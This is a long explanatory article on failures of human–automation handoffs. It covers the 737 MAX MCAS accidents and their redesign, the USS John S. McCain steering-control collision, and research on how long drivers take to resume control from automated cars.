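On 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add details of the fault to the MAX's runaway-stabilizer procedure. The revision described the repeated nose-down trim and told crews to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Other regulators, including Ethiopia's, followed. Pilots received Boeing's written instructions but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

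Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigator, gives the runway's elevation as 7,656 feet in its summary of the Ethiopian investigation. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's.

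Just over a minute after lift-off, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds after it stopped, the captain trimmed part of the way back. MCAS ran again five seconds after he released the trim switch. This time he reversed all of the second movement but not what remained of the first, so the aircraft was still out of balance.

The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and moved them within about 40 seconds of the first activation. They had recognised the fault much sooner than the first Lion Air crew. The override stopped the stabilizer from moving, as its designers intended, but it also left the stabilizer nose-down and disabled the thumb switches, the easiest way to bring it back.

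The trim wheel was now the crew's only means of moving the stabilizer. Ethiopia's preliminary report records that about a minute later the first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain that it was not working. Air load on the tail was the likely reason. The wheel drives a screw that tilts the stabilizer. When a pilot pulls the column hard to hold up a nose-down aircraft, the deflected elevators put a load on the stabilizer that resists turning the screw nose-up. That load grows with roughly the square of airspeed, so it nearly doubles between 250 and 350 knots. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its normal limit.

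Pilots can reduce the load on the trim wheel by slowing down, or by briefly easing the column forward and turning the wheel while the elevators are unloaded. Easing the column forward lets the nose drop, which a crew close to high ground would be reluctant to allow. The wheel needed no electricity, so in one sense it was independent of the faulty system, but it had to move the same stabilizer against the same aerodynamic forces.

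The first Lion Air crew had used the wheel until landing. They had been trimming back with the thumb switches before they cut the power, so they probably began with less load on the screw. In a note to its instructions after the Lion Air accident, Boeing told pilots they could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before moving the cutout switches, but did not require it. A crew in a hurry to stop the stabilizer had an obvious reason to move the cutout switches first.

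The recorder shows two very brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches about 32 seconds before impact. The stabilizer responded, so somebody had evidently restored the power, probably to get the electric trim back. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS ran again and the nose went down, and everyone on board died in the crash.

### What Boeing expected pilots to do

In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, compared the three flights with the pilot that Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* lists four assumptions from Boeing's analysis of flight control failures:

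- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They would need no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act at once to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the configuration or flight conditions.
- They would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. They were consistent with FAA guidance that heavy control forces would not last for "any significant duration", because the pilot would trim them away immediately.

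The assumptions affected how much protection the design needed. Engineers rate a possible failure by its consequences, and more serious ratings require stronger safeguards. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which covers a significant increase in workload. The next level up, "hazardous", applies when the workload is so high that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. Choosing between the two therefore required judging what the pilots would be able to do.

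Boeing tested MCAS failures in a simulator in 2012. The cases included MCAS running to its limit, then 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, and a runaway lasting three seconds. Boeing judged that MCAS running until the pilot responded would be no more severe than the three-second runaway, which suggests that it expected pilots to respond within about three seconds. In 2016 it raised the limit at low speeds to 2.5 degrees. At the rate recorded on Lion Air 610, MCAS would take two to three seconds to reach the original limit and about ten to reach the new one. Boeing reassessed the stronger version with pilots in the simulator and by engineering analysis, and kept the same severity rating. It decided that the three-second runaway needed no new piloted test at low speed, because three seconds of movement would not reach the new limit.

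None of the three crews stopped the first activation partway. The captain of Lion Air 610 began to trim back about 11 seconds after it started, and the captain of the Ethiopian flight began after about 12. By then, the stabilizer had completed a movement of nine or ten seconds. The pilots may have responded first with the column, so these times do not measure how long they took to notice.

In the simulator, the test pilots also faced a much simpler problem than the airline crews did. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly, so the pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this in service, so the test had no stick shaker and no disagreeing airspeeds or altitudes. On the real flights, the alarms started before MCAS had done anything, and they pointed to checklists other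 than the one for a runaway stabilizer. Lion Air 610's crew had begun looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist well before the repeated trimming started, and they never reached the runaway-stabilizer checklist.

A single sensor thus caused both the unwanted movement and the alarms that made it hard to diagnose. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert might have identified the common source. It was meant to appear on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. It is uncertain how much the alert would have helped, because Boeing did not regard it as a safety feature and its checklist only warned pilots that airspeed and altitude might be wrong, without prescribing any action.

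The trim wheel was also a weaker clue than Boeing supposed. The 737 normally trims itself during a climb through another function, the speed trim system, so pilots are used to seeing the wheel turn on its own. When KNKT's team flew the MAX in Boeing's simulator in December 2018, they found that MCAS with the flaps up behaved much like speed trim with the flaps down and trimmed at the same rate. Boeing expected crews to recognise continuous unwanted trim as a runaway, but MCAS paused after ten seconds at most, or as soon as a pilot touched the thumb switches.

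The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It compared the two accidents with Air France 447, whose crew also could not connect a series of failure messages with the right procedure. The NTSB's criticism holds even though the pilots did some of what Boeing expected. The captain of Lion Air 610 repeatedly trimmed back against the column forces, much as expected under the third assumption, but that assumption did not cover what would happen after he released the switch.

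### The argument that the procedure was enough

Many pilots and some investigators have argued that the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure would have saved both aircraft. The first Lion Air flight is direct evidence for this, since its crew knew nothing about MCAS and still landed safely by cutting power to the stabilizer trim motor. In KNKT's simulator sessions, the procedure solved the problem, and the aircraft stayed controllable as long as the pilots countered MCAS with the thumb switches.

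The flight crew had weaknesses as well. The Lion Air first officer's training record includes a 2016 remark about difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight, and an earlier one about failing to identify a checklist. He could not recall the airspeed memory items when the captain asked. KNKT did not blame the design alone. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in KNKT's findings and describes Boeing as the catalyst in a series of events that also required the other factors.

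The dispute became public over the Ethiopian accident. Ethiopia's investigation bureau (EAIB) completed its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* in December 2022 and left out the American comments on its draft. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. It maintained that proper crew management under the procedures of the time "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane", even with the unwanted nose-down inputs. The French investigators also published separate comments, as Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* describes.

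This position is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of Boeing in 2019. A crew can make recoverable errors on an aircraft whose design made those errors likely, and an investigation that omits either the errors or the design will teach airlines or manufacturers less than it could. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power, which made the trim wheel harder to turn, and better speed control might well have saved them. They or someone acting for them also restored power to a system they had correctly disabled.

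The argument is weaker as a defence of the original design, though, because the procedure helps only crews who identify the fault. Of the three crews that faced it, one found the cutout switches after several rounds of trimming, one never found them, and the third found them quickly but with the aircraft already badly out of balance. KNKT's simulator team knew which fault to expect, as Casner's pilots did in the rehearsed versions of their emergencies. Even so, when the team let two full MCAS activations go uncorrected, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

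The procedure also depended on an order of actions that it did not spell out. In a classic runaway, it is best to cut power to the trim motor at once, because the stabiliser keeps moving until the crew does so. With MCAS, it was better to trim back fully first and then cut the power within the five seconds before the next command. Pilots who followed the old sequence exactly as practised could be left with a trim wheel they could not turn.

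### The redesign and the rules since

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, and airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. In its November 2020 review, the FAA (2020) reversed the earlier reliance on a prompt crew response. The new standard was that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

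Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the angle must come back down before it can act again, so releasing a thumb switch no longer starts a new cycle. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total, which leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the nose, and states that they can always override it with the column. Pulling on the column is effective again because MCAS can do less to the stabilizer, but the column has not been made a stop switch again.

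While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA also found an extremely unlikely computer fault, unrelated to the sensor, that would have required pilots to respond promptly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and stops a faulty trim command. Boeing also made the disagreement message work on every MAX.

Pilots still need to know what to do if these protections fail. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required MAX pilots to train in a full flight simulator before returning to the aircraft. The sessions include a runaway stabilizer that pilots must correct with the trim wheel, so they feel how hard the wheel is to turn before they have to use it in flight. A simulator can teach this only if it reproduces the force accurately.

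The new standard applied to the MAX's stabilizer system, but the assumptions Boeing had relied on were part of the general process for certifying airliners. The NTSB made seven recommendations to change that process. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure whenever they assume that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and it wanted aircraft systems to show crews which action to take first when several alerts appear together. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

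In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. From the end of 2022, the Act barred the FAA from approving a new airliner type unless its alerting system helps the crew prioritise their actions. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add another check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. The FAA rewrote its general rules on system safety in 2024. When manufacturers assess a failure, they may still count on pilots to take corrective action, provided the aircraft gives the crew the information they need to do so.

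## The destroyer John S. McCain: losing track of who was steering

The helmsman's wheel on the American destroyer John S. McCain stopped having any effect because control of the rudders had moved to the station beside his without anyone noticing. A little over three minutes later, at 05:23:58 on 21 August 2017, the tanker Alnic MC struck the destroyer in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48.

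The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, published that November, reconstruct the events almost second by second. The NTSB, which also investigates accidents at sea, adopted its own report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, in June 2019. Some passages were redacted because the Navy had marked them as controlled information. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reprinted all 27 of the NTSB's findings. Both investigations concluded that the steering machinery had worked throughout.

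### Who could steer, and from where

The McCain had received a new touchscreen system, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, in 2016. Its helm and lee helm stations were side by side at one console. A sailor at the helm could control both the rudders and the engines, or the captain could leave steering at the helm and move speed control to the lee helm. Sailors could also steer from two other stations on the bridge and from *after steering*, a backup station near the stern.

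Sailors used drop-down menus to transfer control between stations. They had to transfer steering and each of the two propeller shafts separately, so handing over control of speed took two transfers. On-screen sliders set the speed of the shafts, and when the sliders were *ganged*, or linked, moving one moved both.

Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that in the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved from one to the other. In backup manual mode, the system automatically offered control to the other stations, and a sailor at any of them could accept without a reply from the helm. This was meant to let sailors elsewhere take over the rudders if an attack destroyed the bridge.

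The captain had ordered backup manual mode at 04:36, just after the latest of many false alarms. The system had issued 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering, and he had stopped trusting it. He told investigators that he and two other captains considered its automated functions too complex for crowded waters. A program still determined whose wheel moved the rudders in backup manual mode, although the word "manual" suggests a direct connection. The captain thought this mode was simpler and did not realise that it also removed the need for both sailors to agree to a transfer.

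### From 05:20:39 to 05:23:58

At about 05:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold course and adjust the throttles at the same time, so he ordered the lee helm to take over the throttles. Nobody had planned this. The helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times before and could remember splitting the controls only once or twice. The boatswain's mate of the watch, who supervised both sailors, leaned over the console to transfer control of the shafts.

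The US Navy's timeline shows which station held each control from then on.

| From | Steering | Port shaft | Starboard shaft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 05:20:39 | Helm | Helm | Helm |
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | Helm | Helm |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Helm |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | After steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | Lee helm | Lee helm |
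| 05:23:27 | After steering | Lee helm | Lee helm |

Control of the steering was transferred eight seconds before control of the first shaft. The NTSB thought someone had probably taken it at the lee helm station, but could not establish who. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's analysis, the boatswain's mate and the lee helmsman both said they had been transferring thrust. The helmsman also denied touching anything that could have transferred the steering. The finding of human error therefore rests on the system's logs and the Navy's component tests.

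The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder against the current. When steering passed to the lee helm, the rudders moved to the centre and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman tried the wheel a little each way, got no response, and reported that he had lost steering. This took about 20 seconds, and the ship was still only just over a degree off course.

The crew then responded as if the machinery had failed. The conning officer, who gives the steering orders, told the helmsman to switch to the reserve steering units, which he did within about 15 seconds. The switch made no difference because the units already in use were working. The bridge also sent sailors to after steering, and the first arrived at 05:21:55.

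Meanwhile, the transfer of speed control was half finished. The boatswain's mate had transferred the port shaft, then stopped to announce the emergency over the intercom, and the lee helm did not get control of the starboard shaft until 05:22:04. A second later, the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman reduced the port throttle, but the throttles were no longer linked, so the port shaft slowed to 44 revolutions a minute while the starboard shaft continued at 87. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that links the throttles, but the investigators found that they had stayed separate.

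The order to slow down was prudent for a ship that would not steer, but because one propeller was pushing much harder than the other, slowing down also turned the McCain towards the tanker. By the Navy's figures, the ship swung about 13 degrees to the left in the minute before the order and about 33 degrees in the 80 seconds after it. The uneven thrust was probably the main reason the turn sharpened, although control of the rudders was transferred twice near the end of that period. The captain recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while his ship veered left.

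The captain's second-in-command noticed at 05:22:45 that the ship was not slowing as it should, and the captain ordered 5 knots. Neither realised that the throttles were mismatched. The lee helm matched them at 05:23:24, 34 seconds before the collision.

By then the bridge had briefly regained the steering. A gCaptain forum thread, *The Navy Installed Touch-screen Steering Systems To Save Money*, quotes the NTSB's account of what followed. The helmsman realised his wheel was working again, and the captain ordered 15 degrees of right rudder. Before the helmsman could turn the wheel, the sailors in after steering took back control, because they were still following the earlier order to do so. They had not checked their console, which held a command for 33 degrees of left rudder. Sailors on the bridge saw the rudders swing as far as 15 degrees left before the sailors aft corrected them to 15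 degrees right. The ship had almost stopped turning when the tanker hit it.

Two transfers of steering control moved the rudders although nobody meant to turn them. The lee helm took over with its rudder setting at zero, and the after steering station took over with its setting at hard left. Engineers could have prevented both movements by making each station match the rudders' current angle before it took control.

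The tanker's crew did not know about the destroyer's steering problem. The tanker's master saw the destroyer turn but assumed it would pass safely ahead, according to Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The destroyer's crew had changed its mast lights to show that it could not manoeuvre, but did not announce this by radio. The NTSB found that a radio call would have given the master information he needed to act.

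### Why nobody looked for the steering

An unresponsive wheel could mean that the steering had failed or that another station had control. Each screen named the station in control, but in a small box of green text only slightly larger than ordinary print, and a sailor had to think to check it. The helmsman made something close to a mode error, because he was steering correctly at a station that was no longer in control.

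The ship's recent history also gave the crew reason to suspect a breakdown. The US Naval Safety Command's collection of lessons, *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, describes a similar bias on another ship. Because that crew had had steering trouble before, they treated false gyrocompass readings as a loss of steering and broke away from the vessel they were refuelling beside.

Computer-assisted mode might have exposed the McCain's error at once, because the helmsman would have had to approve the transfer. But he was expecting to hand over the throttles and might have approved the wrong request by reflex, especially if the two requests looked alike. A confirmation is most useful when it names the control being transferred and the person receiving it, because that person can then test the control. The McCain's helmsman found the problem quickly because he tested his wheel, but the lee helmsman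 did not know he controlled the rudders and so had no reason to test them.

The crew also had an override that could have solved the problem without anyone finding its cause. The helm and after steering each had a large red button that transferred steering to that station from every other. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button on the bridge when the helmsman first reported losing steering would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The timing supports this, since the McCain had barely left its course and the tanker was still more than 500 yards away.

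The button would have been especially useful because the first transfer had also changed the steering mode. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, quotes the NTSB's finding that steering went from backup manual to computer-assisted when it moved to the lee helm. If the usual rule then applied, the helmsman could not have taken steering back through the menus without the lee helmsman's agreement.

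Many of the crew believed that the red button sent steering control to the stern. Accounts differ on whether anyone pressed the one on the bridge. Miller and colleagues write that a sailor in after steering pressed the button there at 05:23:01, and that another sailor then pressed the bridge button to help send control aft, which brought it back to the helm instead. Professional Mariner reports that nobody pressed the bridge button. The Navy's timeline shows that the helm took control at 05:23:16, but not how.

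In either case, the crew misunderstood an override that was within reach. If Miller and colleagues are right, the override also took steering away from the sailors who had just been told to use it. An emergency stop on a factory machine does the same thing whoever presses it, but this button's effect depended on where the sailor was standing. Under stress, a sailor would have to remember that the button meant "steer from here", and many of the McCain's crew had learned the opposite.

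### Discipline, training and design

The US Navy mainly blamed the crew. Its announcement, *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), attributed the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" and named poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. The captain and the chief petty officer responsible for training later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

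There is evidence for this view. The Navy has a larger and more specialised team for entering port, the sea and anchor detail, which includes a master helmsman and a designated lee helmsman. Three of the captain's officers had recommended calling out this team earlier, but he declined because he wanted the crew to get more rest. If the team had been in place before the ship entered the strait, separate sailors would already have been handling steering and speed, and nobody would have needed to transfer control while close to other ships. The Navy judged that a collision would then have been unlikely.

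But his worry about rest was reasonable. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night. The NTSB found that fatigue had affected the crew's ability to respond.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary of its investigation, gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It named the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor, along with the crew's loss of situational awareness and failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering. It also found that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", which is a weaker claim than saying the design caused the collision.

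The evidence on training favours the NTSB's account. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, so even disciplined sailors had no written steps to follow. The Navy's qualification did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer either. The chief petty officer who trained them said he had received only 30 minutes to an hour of instruction himself. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from a cruiser with a different console. Individual carelessness is unlikely to explain why many of the crew made the same mistake about the red button.

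The Navy's report is unclear about what should have happened. According to its narrative, the captain ordered only speed control to move to the lee helm. But a later finding criticises the supervisors because none of them ordered *steering* to move there, "as would have been appropriate" to carry out his order.

It is harder to tell how much the touchscreen contributed. The NTSB identified specific weaknesses, such as having to transfer each shaft separately and throttles that didn't let the operator feel a mismatch, but nobody ran the same emergency with levers and with touchscreens to compare error rates. Other destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident, but smaller problems may have gone unrecorded, because a Navy database of faults in important ship systems contained no reports on it until well after the collision.

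Crews have also lost track of steering on other ships. Naval Safety Command describes a ship that did not respond to the helm as it left a pier, because control had been left at the after steering station in the stern since the previous day's checks. When the alarm sounded, the sailor at that station tried to take control but sent it to the bridge instead. The crew took up to 20 minutes to work out what had happened, while tugs held the ship in place. On another ship, a sailor mistook a ringing telephone for the steering alarm and took control without permission while the ship was alongside another vessel. These incidents suggest that the McCain's crew were not unusually prone to such errors, but they cannot show whether touchscreens make the errors more common, because Naval Safety Command doesn't say whether either ship had them.

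The Navy came close to conceding this in its instructions after the accident. It warned destroyer crews that having several control stations could lead to "inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location". It also told captains to have one sailor steer and another control speed whenever they used the system. The McCain's captain had been trying to set up the same arrangement, but in heavy traffic.

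### Bringing back the levers

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. It wanted destroyers with this system to use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, which would restore the requirement for two people to agree. Captains may be reluctant to comply if those modes keep producing false alarms, as they did on the McCain. It also asked for:

- written procedures for moving steering and thrust between all the bridge stations;
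- technical manuals that explain how to gang and ungang the throttles;
- qualifications that require sailors to demonstrate these transfers;
- use of an existing industry standard for ship design, ASTM F1166, when the Navy modernises its controls.

The remaining two concerned radio calls and sleep.

USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that the Navy surveyed its crews after the accident and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw ship programmes, called the destroyers' helm system "overly complex". The crews' preferences do not prove that mechanical throttles are safer, but one reason to think they are is that an operator can tell by sight or touch whether the throttles are working together, as the NTSB report noted in a passage quoted by Naval Technology.

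The new levers supplement the touchscreen. Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* quotes a Navy spokeswoman as saying that anyone on the bridge could see at once if the levers were mismatched. A mechanical lock can also join them. The levers would have made the McCain's second error much easier to spot, but they would have done little about the first, because they don't show which station controls the rudders.

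The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020, on the USS Ramage. It told Miller and colleagues about a seven-year programme to put levers and simpler touchscreens on new destroyers and to refit 32 existing ones. Later announcements show that the work has continued, but slowly. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors from the destroyers Mitscher and Mahan training on the levers at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia in November 2022. A second article by Sullivan (2023), under almost the same title, covers a session the following May for the crew of the Fitzgerald, which was not due to receive the new version until the next year. Neither article gives the number of ships refitted.

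The Navy has since begun to change the software as well. Ell (2025), in *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*, reports that the USS Delbert D. Black was the first destroyer to receive a government-built control system, developed for aircraft carriers and meant to reduce the differences between ships. The fleet has more than 20 kinds of control console, according to Naval Safety Command, and the new system adds another until the changeover is complete. Its first users trained in the same Philadelphia laboratory, where instructors can simulate faults and failures on a replica of the bridge.

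## Drivers asked to take back control from an automated car

A driver who takes over from an automated car has no crew or checklist to consult and has probably never practised the handoff. The car may request it at motorway speed and allow only a few seconds. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (manual driving) to 5 (a car that can drive itself everywhere). Two of the middle levels rely on a driver who can take over.

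At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver is officially on the loop and must supervise it constantly and be ready to intervene. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver is outside the loop and may read or watch a film while the system is working within its limits, but has to resume driving when the car issues a takeover request.

Drivers don't always supervise as Level 2 requires. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, 19 on real roads. With the automation on, the 1,482 participants showed no significant difference in mental workload, but they were more likely to look away from the road and do other things. A Level 2 driver may therefore be as distracted as a Level 3 driver, even though Level 2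 cars are designed for a driver who is watching the road.

### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h detects roadworks blocking its lane 233 metres ahead, seven seconds away. It sounds a chime, and the driver has to notice it, put down her phone, look up, and get her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She then has to see which lane is open, check whether another car is in it, and decide whether to brake or steer.

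Her takeover time ends when she first brakes or steers, but the takeover does not. She still has to complete the lane change and settle the car in its new lane. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, call the time that remains the *takeover buffer*:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

If the driver first steers after three seconds, she has a buffer of four seconds, or 133 metres if the car has not slowed down. The buffer has to cover the manoeuvre and any mistake she makes in starting it. It is negative if she first acts after the deadline.

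### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover experiments. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each of these is the average for a group, not a single takeover as later writers sometimes describe it, so the slowest individuals took longer still.

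Much of that range comes from differences in the task. The drivers who averaged almost 20 seconds had a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, people averaged 0.87 seconds, but their only task was to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because the other conditions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences across studies.

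| Change in the experiment | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

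The results for sound and vibration rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time. An earlier review found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they think they need to. With time to spare, drivers check the mirrors or adjust their posture before taking the wheel. Observed takeover times are therefore a poor guide to how much time drivers need. A manufacturer that cut the time it allows from seven seconds to four would probably record faster takeovers, and might wrongly conclude that four seconds was enough.

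Drivers responded about a second faster to the second takeover request in an experiment than to the first, which is a large difference. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the published averages include takeovers by drivers who had just practised. An owner who gets a first takeover request after months of uneventful driving will probably be slower. Casner's pilots showed a similar gap between rehearsed and unexpected emergencies, in the quality of their responses as well as the speed.

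Holding a phone slows the driver's response far more than watching a film on a fixed screen does. In a separate experiment, Zhang found that moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. The size of the delay from a handheld device is less certain. When the researchers used a statistical model to separate the factors, a handheld device raised the average takeover time in a typical urgent case from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, less than half the effect in the direct comparisons.

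The evidence is mixed on whether traffic slows takeovers. In Zhang's within-experiment comparisons, drivers took about half a second longer with other vehicles around. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. But a review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, links higher traffic volumes with shorter takeover times. Traffic gives a driver more to check but can make the situation more urgent, so its effect may depend on the scenario.

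Age had no consistent effect in the six experiments that compared younger and older groups, although reactions generally slow with age. Older drivers may take over more cautiously and become less absorbed in other tasks, which would hide some of the difference in reactions.

### What a warning can do

A driver looking at a phone can miss a dashboard light. She can hear an alert wherever she is looking, and vibration in the seat or wheel can get her attention even when she is watching and listening to something else. In Zhang's model, adding vibration to an audible request reduced the average takeover time from 2.15 to 1.80 seconds.

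Combining signals shortens response times up to a point. In an experiment by Yoon, Kim and Ji, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, drivers watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.23 to sound, 2.18 to vibration, and 1.88 to vibration and a visual signal together. Adding sound to that pair brought no further improvement, with an average of 1.95 seconds. The standard deviation in each condition was around a second, so response times varied much more between drivers than between types of warning.

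Estimates of the overall benefit also vary. The review of 51 studies reports that takeover alerts reduced takeover time by 64.7% and that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, reduced it by 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that having a request at all saved 0.58 seconds, only about a fifth of their average takeover time. They advise designers to put less effort into new kinds of request and more into preparing drivers and detecting problems earlier.

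Takeover requests that indicated where the hazard was had no effect on average takeover time, but they could help the driver steer the right way. An experiment that measured only the driver's first input would not detect this benefit.

If a warning comes very early and the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong, she may treat it as a false alarm and go back to her phone. The captain of the McCain similarly stopped trusting his ship's steering system after dozens of alerts.

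### Why an average cannot set the time budget

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real group of drivers. Suppose that takeover times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal bell curve and the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses. The median is 2.5 seconds, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The share of drivers who have not acted by time *t* is

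share still to act = 1 − Φ(ln(*t* / 2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a seven-second budget, ln(7 / 2.5) is about 1.03, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2.06. About 2% of drivers are slower than that. For four seconds, the result is 0.94, and about 17% are slower. The mean of this distribution is 2.8 seconds, so a budget equal to the mean would be too short for 40% of drivers.

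The drivers may also be holding phones, or the car may need time to respond after they act. The next table first multiplies the median by 1.26, the effect of a handheld device in Zhang's model. The last column drops this adjustment and instead requires drivers to act two seconds before the deadline, to leave time for the manoeuvre.

| Time budget | Too late, original drivers | Too late, with a handheld device | Too late, if the manoeuvre needs two seconds |
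|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 17% | 32% | 67% |
| 7 s | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |

When drivers have seven seconds to take back control, using a phone adds only about 0.65 seconds to the median takeover time but almost triples the share who act too late. If two of those seconds are needed for the manoeuvre, that share quadruples. For all but one driver in 100,000 to act in time, drivers would need about 21 seconds' warning, and a car at 130 km/h would travel more than 750 metres in those 21 seconds.

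Very slow responses may be more common among real drivers than this curve suggests, because the response times of drivers who have fallen asleep follow a different distribution from those of drivers who are slow to put down a book. Experiments also tend to leave out the worst cases. A participant who never responds has no takeover time to count, so the average comes out too short. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish what time budget would be safe.

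Researchers have often given drivers seven seconds to take back control in experiments, following a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues that compared seven seconds with five. That study found that drivers had low awareness of the situation after seven seconds. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments, with recommended times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest time they had tested or a longer one. These results are good evidence that the shorter times were inadequate, but they do not establish that the recommended times are long enough.

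The recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, most of the budget would come after the driver's first input, a period that takeover-time experiments do not measure.

### Touching the controls and driving well

Researchers disagree about when manual driving begins. Some say it begins when the driver is physically ready, with hands on the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the first conscious input, which experimenters usually identify by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. This threshold is easy to measure, but passing it doesn't prove that the input was conscious, because a startled driver who jerks the wheel also passes it immediately.

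Drivers get physically ready in about the same time in different scenarios, possibly because reaching for the wheel is partly a reflex. They take longer to understand the road when there is more to understand. In some experiments, drivers who had little time to take over or a high mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of an emergency rather than good design.

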